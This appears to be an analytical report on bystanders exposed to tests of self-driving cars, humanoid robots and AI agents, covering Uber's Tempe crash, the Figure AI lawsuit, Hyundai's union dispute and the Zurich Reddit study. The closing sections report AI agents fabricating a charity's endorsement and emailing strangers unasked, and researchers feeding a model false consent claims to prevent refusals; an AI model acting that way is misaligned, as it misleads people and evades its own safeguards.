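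A short stage is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, the chance that it makes none in 50,000 miles is below 1%. The company and the DMV will probably see several, if somebody recognises and records them. Engineers can use near misses to find a fault before it kills anyone, and they can recreate rare situations in simulation or on a track. The safety case can combine this evidence, and it deserves far more weight than the mileage in judging the risk of rare disasters.

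The calculation also assumes that the car and the conditions stay the same. New software may behave differently, so miles driven on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one, and miles on dry suburban roads provide little evidence about driving in snow. In the first phase, the record also reflects the car and its safety driver together. If the driver prevents every crash, the company learns that the pair is safe but must examine the interventions to judge the software alone.

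Uber's record shows that high test mileage is weak evidence of safety. By the time of the crash, its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If each trip covered the whole 11.2-mile loop, that makes 560,000 miles, more than 11 times the mileage California now requires for a stage of testing with a light vehicle. Uber could have met that requirement with a car whose software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A reviewer who asked how the software handled such pedestrians would have had a better chance of finding the fault. In December 2018, nine months after the crash, the NTSB told the US transport department that developers' road testing "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and that developers should define safety before a pilot begins.

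### The argument from future lives saved

Supporters of road tests reply that roads are already deadly, with nearly 40,000 deaths in the United States in 2024. If self-driving cars eventually prevented a quarter of those deaths, each month of delay would mean more than 800 additional deaths. Developers cannot build such cars using test tracks alone, so exposing the public to some risk seems unavoidable. A regulator who blocks a test prevents deaths that people would have noticed, but may allow many more that nobody will trace to the decision.

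Safety data from driverless services now give this argument some support. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company's own researchers made the comparison, and its cars drove in a few cities that it had chosen, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. The data are weaker evidence about deaths. An average human driver would be involved in fewer than one over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would not have shown that Waymo's cars cause fewer.

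Waymo's results also come from a mature service. They support the claim that road testing can lead to safer cars, but they don't show that every developer's prototype is safe enough to test, or that every test helps make cars safer. Uber, for example, never turned its Tempe programme into a driverless service of its own.

The main objection is that road tests put some people at risk to save the lives of others. Medical researchers may not expose people to serious danger without their consent, even if the results could save future patients, and it is hard to see why a car company should have more freedom. Herzberg could not refuse the risk, and she will not benefit from whatever Uber learned. Uber also tested in only a handful of cities, so residents of those cities faced danger for the sake of drivers and pedestrians everywhere.

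The best answer to this objection is a comparison with learner drivers. Learners drive worse than average and practise among strangers who never agreed to it, and society accepts this because everybody needs new drivers to learn somewhere. Pedestrians are also among those who would gain most from cars that notice them. Someone who did not know whether a test would harm them or better cars would later save them might well agree to a careful testing programme.

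The comparison with learner drivers works only if the supervised car is about as safe as ordinary traffic. A driving instructor stays alert partly because learners make mistakes all the time, but the Tempe operator was watching a car that usually drove well. Uber had not properly assessed whether the car and operator together were safe enough, and Arizona had not asked whether they were. Bystanders' imagined agreement to careful testing does not cover a test like that.

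Even someone who fully accepts the argument from future lives has to ask how much a precaution delays safer cars. Some precautions do slow a company down. When Uber returned to public roads, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 miles an hour, and it must have learned less there than on its five routes around Tempe. But a second operator mainly costs wages, and Uber's engineers got Volvo's emergency braking to run alongside their own software once they tried. Dozens of companies were working on the same problem, so such measures at one of them would hardly have delayed safer cars. The crash itself kept Uber's test cars off public roads for nine months.

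## Humanoid robots among workers at Figure AI and Hyundai

Arizona let Uber test self-driving cars on its roads without requiring the company to show how it would protect pedestrians. An employer that tests a robot among its own staff has less freedom because workplace safety law requires it to address serious hazards before they injure anyone.

Workers also differ from pedestrians in that they usually know the robot is there, some helped to build it, and all agreed to take the job. But they can still be bystanders, since accepting a job does not mean agreeing to every test the employer later runs a few feet from their desks, and refusing may cost them wages.

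Two disputes over humanoids, robots with roughly human arms and legs, show how far the law protects people in her position. In one, a safety engineer sued Figure AI, a Silicon Valley robot maker. In the other, the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea demanded a veto over robots in its members' factories.

### The safety engineer's complaint

Robert Gruendel was Figure's head of product safety until the company dismissed him in September 2025. He filed his complaint in federal court in Northern California on 21 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He is suing for whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination. His allegations are unproven, and Figure disputes them.

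Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes much of the complaint. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing.

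He says that in July 2025 he measured how hard a robot could hit. It moved at "super-human speed" and struck with 20 times the force at which people begin to feel pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He wrote to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robot could permanently injure people, and got no reply. He then told the chief engineer that staff should be moved away from the robots at once. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it, and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

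*‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, adds that employees allegedly worked close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. Figure also allegedly gave up certifying the emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that he was being dismissed because of a change in business direction, and that it had praised his work and raised his pay by $10,000 a few weeks earlier. In June 2025 he praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn, which the company may cite, but the post was mainly about the robot's battery, and employees seldom use LinkedIn to criticise their employer.

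The court may never decide whether the robots were dangerous, because either side could win without anyone repeating the impact tests. California's main whistleblower law protects employees who had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation, even if they were mistaken. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but the employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

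If Gruendel's account is right, the only person at Figure responsible for making the tests safe needed approval from managers who wanted to move quickly and could dismiss him. A university team running the same tests on volunteers would have needed approval from an ethics board whose members did not work for the project.

### What US law requires of the employer

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, has no standard written specifically for robots. It relies on broader rules, such as those on guarding machines, and on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. To prove a breach of the clause, OSHA must establish four elements:

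- The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard, and its employees were exposed to it.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible measure would have removed the hazard or materially reduced it.

Gruendel's allegations, if true, would largely meet all four elements. Employees stood within reach of the robots. A written warning from the head of product safety is strong evidence that the company recognised the danger. The third element depends on how bad the injury would probably be if an accident happened, so OSHA would not have to calculate how often robots malfunction. Gruendel had also proposed a feasible measure, keeping people further away.

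An employee's willingness to take the risk is not a defence for the employer. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a similar argument after an orca killed Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida, in 2010. OSHA had cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause and called for barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales during shows. SeaWorld replied that its trainers were skilled and that close contact was central to its business. The court upheld the citation by two votes to one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the government should not protect performers and athletes from dangers they knowingly accept.

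The US Labor Department moved towards Kavanaugh's view in July 2025, when it proposed to exempt dangers that are inseparable from some professional activities, mainly in sport and entertainment. A robot company would struggle to use such an exemption, because an engineer can avoid the danger by testing a robot's arm from behind a screen.

Figure is based in California, which enforces workplace safety through its own agency. Every employer there must have a written injury prevention programme that names the person responsible and sets out how the company will find hazards, investigate injuries and train staff. A company with no formal safety procedures would breach that rule even if its robots never touched anyone. But the penalties are small for a company that investors valued at $39 billion in 2025. The maximum federal fine for a serious violation that year was $16,550.

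Injured employees usually cannot sue their employer either. They receive workers' compensation, which pays medical costs and part of lost wages without proof of fault, and in exchange they give up most claims for damages. Because Figure is both employer and manufacturer, a Figure employee hurt by a prototype would generally be limited to workers' compensation, whereas a customer's employee hurt by the same model could also sue Figure over a defective product.

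### When several employers share a site

Robots are often tested at a customer's site. Figure's second model, the one in Gruendel's impact tests, spent 11 months on an assembly line at a BMW plant in the United States, Futurism reported. If a robot hurts a BMW worker there, it is unclear which company has broken safety law.

OSHA's 1999 policy for worksites with more than one employer classifies employers by whether they created a hazard, exposed their own workers to it, were responsible for correcting it, or controlled the site. One company can have several of these roles, and OSHA can cite more than one company for the same hazard. A robot maker that removed a required guard could be cited for creating the hazard even if only the customer's staff were in danger.

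But the policy allows citations under the general duty clause only against employers that expose their own workers. OSHA has no robot standard, so it relies on this clause for robot hazards that no specific rule covers. If the hazard is a robot's unpredictable behaviour, OSHA can cite the car maker whose staff work beside the robot but not the company that wrote its software, even though the car maker may know much less about how the robot can fail. South Carolina, where the BMW plant is located, has its own enforcement agency, so the details there may differ.

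A contract can partly close this gap, since a customer can refuse to admit a robot until the maker supplies its test results. But the workers are not parties to the contract and may never see the results.

### The narrow right to refuse

US workers have no general right to refuse to work near a prototype. A federal regulation protects them from punishment for refusing only if they genuinely fear death or serious injury, a reasonable person would share that fear, and they have no reasonable alternative. The danger must also be too urgent to wait for an inspector, and the workers must, if possible, have asked the employer to remove it.

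The Supreme Court upheld this regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Their supervisor sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files. The court ruled that the law protected such a refusal, but noted that the regulation does not require employers to pay workers for tasks they refuse.

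An employee who had just watched a robot punch a refrigerator might meet these conditions, but one who merely distrusted a robot that had so far behaved well would not. California's law is broader, covering refusals of work that would break a safety rule and create a "real and apparent hazard" to the worker or others. Even in California, a worker has to identify a violation and a danger, whereas a volunteer in a medical study can leave without giving a reason.

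None of these rules requires the employer to ask for consent, for good reason. If workers could waive their protection, employers could make the waiver a condition of hiring, and people who needed the money would sign it. The law therefore protects workers even if they sign a waiver. But workers then have no say over risks that remain after the employer has met its duty, or over effects that safety law does not cover, such as a robot's cameras recording them all day.

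### Britain's duty to people who are not employees

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also covers customers, children on factory tours and other visitors, whom the US general duty clause leaves out. Section 3 requires employers to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that their business does not expose non-employees to health or safety risks.

An employer can break this law without hurting anyone. In 1993 the Court of Appeal decided a case against the trustees of London's Science Museum, where poorly maintained cooling towers might have released the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease into the street. The prosecution did not show that anyone had breathed in the bacteria, but the court held that the possibility of danger was enough. By the same reasoning, a company that let an unreliable humanoid walk among visitors could commit an offence even if the robot never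 touched any of them.

The standard is also stricter than Learned Hand's formula, which does not require a precaution that costs more than the loss it would prevent. British courts follow *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), under which an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a barrier costs £60,000 and would prevent an expected loss of £50,000. Hand's formula does not require the barrier, but British law probably does, because a cost 1.2 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. In a prosecution, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

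Section 3 comes closer than any of the US rules to making the tester responsible for a bystander's safety, whatever the purpose of the test and whoever employs the bystander. But only the authorities can enforce it, so an injured visitor cannot sue under it. On public roads, the safety regulator generally leaves matters to the police and traffic law. Under Section 3, a company must tell visitors that a robot is experimental only if not knowing would put them at risk.

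### The European duty to consult

The European Union's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to consult workers or their representatives when planning and introducing new technology. The consultation must cover how the choice of equipment, the working conditions and the working environment will affect safety and health. Britain wrote a similar duty into its own regulations while it was an EU member and has kept it.

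Workers can use such a consultation to ask how fast a robot moves, what happens when it loses its balance and how many people it has struck in earlier trials. The employer must listen and respond, but can go ahead even if the workers still object. When a larger employer's decision may substantially change how work is organised, a 2002 directive requires the two sides to consult "with a view to reaching an agreement". The employer must then negotiate seriously, but need not reach an agreement.

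The framework directive also protects workers who leave their posts because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. This right is about as narrow as the American one. The main difference is that European workers should have had the chance to raise the problem months earlier, when moving a walkway or adding a fence was still cheap.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

Laws like these refer to recognised hazards and reasonable precautions, and engineers use technical standards to work out what those terms mean for a robot. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It is voluntary in the United States, but OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to control it.

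Under the standard, people can share a space with a robot in several ways. Sensors can slow the robot as somebody approaches and stop it before they come within reach. A worker can guide the arm by hand, using a control that stops the arm when released. If the company expects contact, it must limit each contact's force and pressure to levels the body can tolerate.

The figures for those levels come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that the 2025 revision incorporated. They are based on experiments in Germany in which researchers pressed a device against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt, so the limits mark the onset of pain, well below injury. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps a person against something and 280 newtons for a brief blow. The specification gives no limit for a brief blow to the head, because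 companies are supposed to prevent such contact wherever they reasonably can.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring. In a collision at speed v, the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring:

½μv² = F² / 2k, so F = v√(μk) and the highest permitted speed is v = F / √(μk).

Here F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ is given by 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂, where m₁ is the mass of the body part and m₂ is the effective mass of the moving robot. For the chest, the specification sets k at 25,000 newtons per metre and m₁ at 40 kilograms.

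For a robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, μ is about 4.4 kilograms, and the arm may move towards a person's chest at no more than 280 / √(4.4 × 25,000), or about 0.84 metres a second. If a 70-kilogram humanoid walks into someone, μ rises to about 25 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 0.35 metres a second, a quarter of ordinary walking pace.

Force is proportional to speed in this formula, so if the robot hits with 20 times the permitted force, as Gruendel's measurements suggest, it would have to move at a twentieth of the speed to comply. The spring is a simplification, and padding would help, but slowing the robot slightly would not make it safe to touch. The company would have to keep people out of reach or accept a robot too slow to be of much use, and anyone in a hurry to sell it has a motive to avoid both.

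The German experiments measured pain thresholds in healthy adults who had agreed to be hurt slightly. Those thresholds may suit a factory's workforce, but they are a poor guide for children or frail people in a home or shop. Aviation and rocket safety rules likewise set separate risk limits for staff and the public.

### Why legged robots need a separate standard

ISO 10218 was developed around robot arms bolted to the floor. Pressing the emergency stop on such an arm brakes it and cuts the power, and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid needs its motors to constantly correct its balance, so it falls if the power is cut.

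The fall can be more dangerous than the problem that made somebody press the button. If a 70-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules, compared with less than 2 joules for the 5-kilogram arm in the earlier example moving at its permitted speed. The person most likely to press the button, perhaps because the robot has just hit a colleague, is also standing close to it.

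Engineers can reduce the danger from a falling robot in several ways, each with a drawback. The robot could kneel or sit before its power goes off, but that takes time and depends on the same software and motors that may have failed. A company could keep everyone outside the area where the robot might land, but then people and robot no longer share the space. It could also hold the robot up with a frame or tether during tests, as laboratories often do, but a tethered robot is of little use in a working factory.

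ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Until such a standard is in use, companies must define a safe stop themselves, and workers and inspectors have no agreed benchmark for checking those definitions. This makes the alleged decision to drop the emergency stop's certification one of the more serious claims against Figure. Being able to stop a test gives people some protection even if nobody asked for their consent, but only if the stop works and does not make the robot fall on them.

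### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robot

Hyundai Motor Group presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2026. It planned to use the robots at its US plant in Georgia from 2028. On 22 January, Hyundai's Korean union warned in a letter that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026).

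The dispute between Hyundai Motor and its union over humanoid robots is mainly about jobs and pay, rather than consent to a dangerous experiment. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) quotes the union's prediction of a "huge employment shock". A robot such as Atlas would cost at most an estimated 14 million won ($9,500) a year to maintain, far less than a worker's wages. The union also suspected that Hyundai wanted to move car production abroad, since its Georgia plant was due to grow from fewer than 100,000 cars a year to more than 500,000. Hyundai, not the union, brought up danger, arguing that robots would mostly take over repetitive and hazardous tasks that people avoid.

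By July, Hyundai and its workers were discussing whether to replace hourly wages, which the company had paid for nearly 60 years, with monthly salaries. Workers complained that robots were taking their overtime pay (Financial News, *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay*, 2026).

Hyundai workers began a series of partial strikes on 13 July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) described the stoppage as the car industry's first over humanoids and quoted the union as saying that Atlas could not take a step onto the production line without workers' "prior consent". A Hyundai official replied that nothing had been decided. Other accounts give the robots a smaller role. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists pay and bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main points of conflict, but not robots.

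The union struck 15 times for a total of 60 hours, ending on 21 August with its first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, worth more than 2.3 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

The settlement of 25 August raised pay and bonuses, but the reported terms do not include a veto over robots. The company and the union agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai launches new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Hyundai also promised to share information openly about new projects. In return, the union accepted that robots and AI were essential to the company's competitiveness, a large concession after its letter in January.

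홍 (2026) reported in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* that Hyundai will hire 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 more in 2028. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) relay a reading of Hyundai's labor deal as a compromise that traded the pace of automation for job security. That seems fair, except that the reported terms do not commit Hyundai to any pace of automation. Its sister company Kia reached a deal the same day that included a joint commitment to preventing serious accidents. But none of the reported terms at either company sets conditions for testing a humanoid robot near staff, such as a minimum distance or a right to see incident reports.

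### What a German works council could do

In its letter, the union demanded a stronger right than workers have in most countries. Germany comes closer than most to granting it. Employees there can elect a works council, which is separate from the union and represents everyone at a site. Its powers under the Works Constitution Act vary by issue.

The council has a right to be informed and consulted about whether to buy robots, but it cannot forbid the purchase. The employer must explain its plans, including any use of artificial intelligence, early enough to take the council's suggestions into account. If the robots would fundamentally change how the plant works, the employer must also negotiate over the change, and the council can obtain a binding plan to compensate employees who lose out.

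The council has a stronger right, called co-determination, over technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this right even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. A humanoid that navigates by camera almost certainly qualifies, so the employer needs the council's agreement before switching it on among staff. The council also has co-determination over how the employer carries out broadly worded safety duties, which could cover robots' walking speed or distance from people.

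If the two sides cannot agree on such a matter, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. The council can therefore delay a test and obtain conditions, but it cannot block a test indefinitely by refusing. Under the Hyundai union's demand, a refusal would have been final. The German procedure also resolves details of a test, such as who may view the recordings, but the strikes in Korea ended in a settlement about bonuses.

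Korea JoongAng Daily's *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스* (2026) argues that European companies with strong unions have introduced humanoids without significant obstacles. Its examples are weak evidence about German works councils, because BMW's robots were working in South Carolina and Mercedes-Benz was testing its own in Hungary. The article also quotes an International Federation of Robotics official as saying that German unions support the machines, but the federation represents the robot industry. Tesla, which has no company-wide union, tested its humanoid at a Texas factory without negotiating with anyone.

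### Consent from a union or from each worker

An employer could instead ask each worker for consent, as a researcher would, but the worker depends on the employer for wages. European data protection authorities think employees are unlikely to be able to refuse freely when an employer asks to process their data, so they discourage employers from relying on such consent. A request to stand next to a prototype has the same problem, and the worker may also know too little to judge the danger. Gruendel's alleged experience suggests that even a senior safety engineer can lose his job after objecting.

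Individual consent is also hard to apply in a shared space. If 40 people work in a hall and one refuses, the employer must cancel the test or move her elsewhere. Cancelling gives one person a veto over the other 39, and moving her may look like a punishment. An employer could avoid this by holding tests in a separate area with paid volunteers and guaranteeing the others their usual work. That would suit early tests, but it becomes impossible once the purpose is to see how the robot performs during an ordinary shift.

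A union or works council can refuse more easily than a single worker can. It can hire its own engineers, compare a company's promises with experience at other plants, and object without exposing any one employee. Hyundai could not ignore strikes that cost it trillions of won, though it could easily have replaced one worker who stayed away from a robot.

Collective consent has its own weaknesses. A union bargains over everything at once, so it can trade away safety or privacy for money, and the workers who get the money may not be those who meet the robot. At Hyundai, 61.55% of voters, or 48.4% of all members, approved the settlement. Nearly 12,000 members voted against it but are still bound by it. A city permit for delivery robots raises the same problem when a majority accepts a burden that falls on a few.

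The vote also left out the workers likely to encounter Atlas first, because Hyundai plans to start in Georgia, where the Korean union does not represent the workforce. Contractors, cleaners and lorry drivers who enter a plant may have no vote either, although a falling robot is just as dangerous to them.

The best arrangement is probably to keep safety law as a minimum that neither workers nor unions can sign away, and to require collective agreement on anything beyond it, such as where tests take place, what the cameras record and who can halt a trial. Each worker would also keep the right to step away from a robot without losing pay. Employers may object that a union could use this power to delay useful machines until it wins unrelated benefits, and the Hyundai dispute suggests the worry is realistic. Germany's conciliation committee is a reasonable answer because it lets a neutral person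 end the deadlock after workers have had their say.

Any such agreement depends on what the workers' representatives know. Hyundai's promise to share information could be more useful than the veto its union failed to get, if the information includes test results and near misses. Figure could not share information about near misses if, as Gruendel alleges, it keeps no record of them.

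## AI agents writing to strangers on Reddit and by email

Someone reading a forum comment may not know that software wrote it, let alone that they are part of a test, whereas workers at Figure and Hyundai at least know when a robot is in the building. Text also costs almost nothing to send, so a small team can reach strangers in many countries without a permit or a vehicle.

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted comments on Reddit and hid the fact that AI had written them. They consulted an ethics committee and read every comment before posting it. Because a person approved each comment, the accounts were not fully autonomous agents, but the people who read the comments were still bystanders. The non-profit Sage had no ethics review and let its agents send strangers emails that nobody had checked, although the email that caused the most anger openly said that it came from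 an AI.

### An experiment on people who wanted an argument

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a symbol called a delta. In their draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers describe how they used deltas from November 2024 to March 2025 to measure how persuasive AI could be.

Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the personalised condition, a language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their last 100 posts and comments. Models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose a winner by comparing them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the team posted the winner from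 one of its accounts after a delay of at least ten minutes.

| Condition | What the models used | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with training on earlier comments that earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | | 3% | 2–3% |

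According to the draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the team randomised only the type of AI reply each post received, while the human figure comes from whoever happened to comment. The team also left out posts that had since been deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, the AI rates are too high. But careless human comments probably don't explain the whole gap, since the personalised AI replies did better than about 98% of users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

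The profiling, which was the most intrusive part of the design, gained the researchers almost nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many comments in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting the difference between the draft's rates of 18.0% and 16.8% would take about 15,600 comments per group, far more than the 478 the team analysed. The study could have detected a large benefit from profiling but not one this small. Researchers can also study personalisation with people who have agreed to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did so with nearly 77,000 participants and found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and instructed the models.

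### Invented witnesses

Researchers used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments on Reddit, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another wrote as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter (404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*).

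Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive of 1,532 comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive with the help of a language model and found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience.

The researchers defended the setting as ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. But those people had not asked for invented evidence. An argument's logic does not depend on who makes it, whereas readers have reason to believe a shelter worker's account of what she has seen only if she exists.

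The researchers also gave the AI false information. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, one of their prompts told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, and that it need not worry about ethics. They probably did this to stop the model from refusing the task.

Some of the harm was to the forum as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. According to the draft, users never suggested during the experiment that AI had written the comments. Members could start to doubt one another only after the researchers disclosed the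 experiment, which gives anyone considering a similar study an incentive to stay silent.

### A committee that could only advise

In April 2024, the Zurich ethics committee reviewed four planned studies, only one of which used AI accounts, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called that study, which took place on Reddit, "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers then broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and did not disclose the study until they had finished.

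The researchers could ignore the committee's advice because its opinions are not legally binding. A US review board could have refused to approve the study, and could have waived consent only if it found, among other things, that the risk was minimal. The draft nevertheless says that the committee approved the study. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the approval covered arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers never sought approval for their switch to personalised replies.

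It is also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers, who have stayed anonymous. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and complained to the university. They said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but could not accept people manipulating members without asking. The university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but declined to block publication. It said that doing so was outside its purview and that the project offered important insights at minimal risk.

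The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, and the company banned the accounts. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The researchers apologised, dropped their plans to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

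The committee had foreseen the main complaints a year earlier. The problem was that it lacked the power to say no, and its advice achieved less than publicity and a company's lawyers did.

### A board that saw code but no people

A review board that can refuse approval cannot protect people if it decides that a study does not involve human subjects. The University of Minnesota's board decided this about a study in which Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They submitted five patches, or proposed changes, from two false accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. People wrote these patches, but an AI agent could now do the same.

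The researchers and their review board apparently concluded that this was not human experimentation (*How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021)). When the kernel's maintainers found out in April 2021, one of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned all contributions from the university. A later review found that none of the flawed code had reached the main kernel (TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*). The researchers' department apologised for the extra work (the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021)).

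The board's conclusion has some basis in US law, which counts people as human subjects only if researchers obtain information about them. Wu and Lu could say that they were studying a review process. But that process consisted of people reading patches, and the study worked only if those people were deceived. The reviewers were in much the same position as pedestrians who serve as unpaid test obstacles for robots.

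*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares the Linux and Reddit studies to human challenge trials in medicine. The medical standards it draws on include public engagement in proportion to the risk, evidence that no other method would work, and precautions for third parties. The Zurich team would have had trouble showing that no other method would work, because OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without writing to anyone. That method cannot show how a poster would answer an AI, but the team could have tried it first.

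### AI Village's emails

Sage's project AI Village gives AI agents computers, a group chat and a goal, and lets the public watch. It began in April 2025 with four agents trying to raise money for charity. Later goals included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game.

Agents running Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Only a few dozen reached a person because the agents had invented most of the addresses, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Sage, which runs AI Village, first wrote that the agents had sent about 300 emails, and later corrected this.

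Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The only charity to answer, Heifer International, turned them down in two replies. One agent treated the rejection as proof that Heifer had reviewed the tool. The agents exaggerated this claim over dozens of emails, until one wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Heifer's staff had spent time writing a polite refusal, and the agents then used the charity's name to mislead others.

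On 25 December the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. One decided to thank Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and found his email address in the public record of a code change. It also wrote to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, two other well-known language designers. Pike replied on social media that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the AI industry's effects on the planet and society, and to its machines thanking him for simpler software.

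The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) argued that the real problem was that agents were sending unsolicited email, without human review, to people who had nothing to do with the experiment, and that Sage's concern with errors missed this. In his view, only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic for an experiment it did not run.

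Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, answered that the agents had emailed few people until recently. The agents had accounts because the project studies real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He expected the emails to waste very little of people's time, but people had reacted more negatively than the team predicted. The team therefore told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He accepted that it should probably have given that instruction during the poverty goal.

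Binksmith was probably right about the time this one project took, but agents looking for someone to thank will tend to pick the same famous people. If 1,000 projects each emailed Pike once a day and he spent 20 seconds on each email, he would lose more than five and a half hours a day, even though each tester could truthfully say that its own share was tiny.

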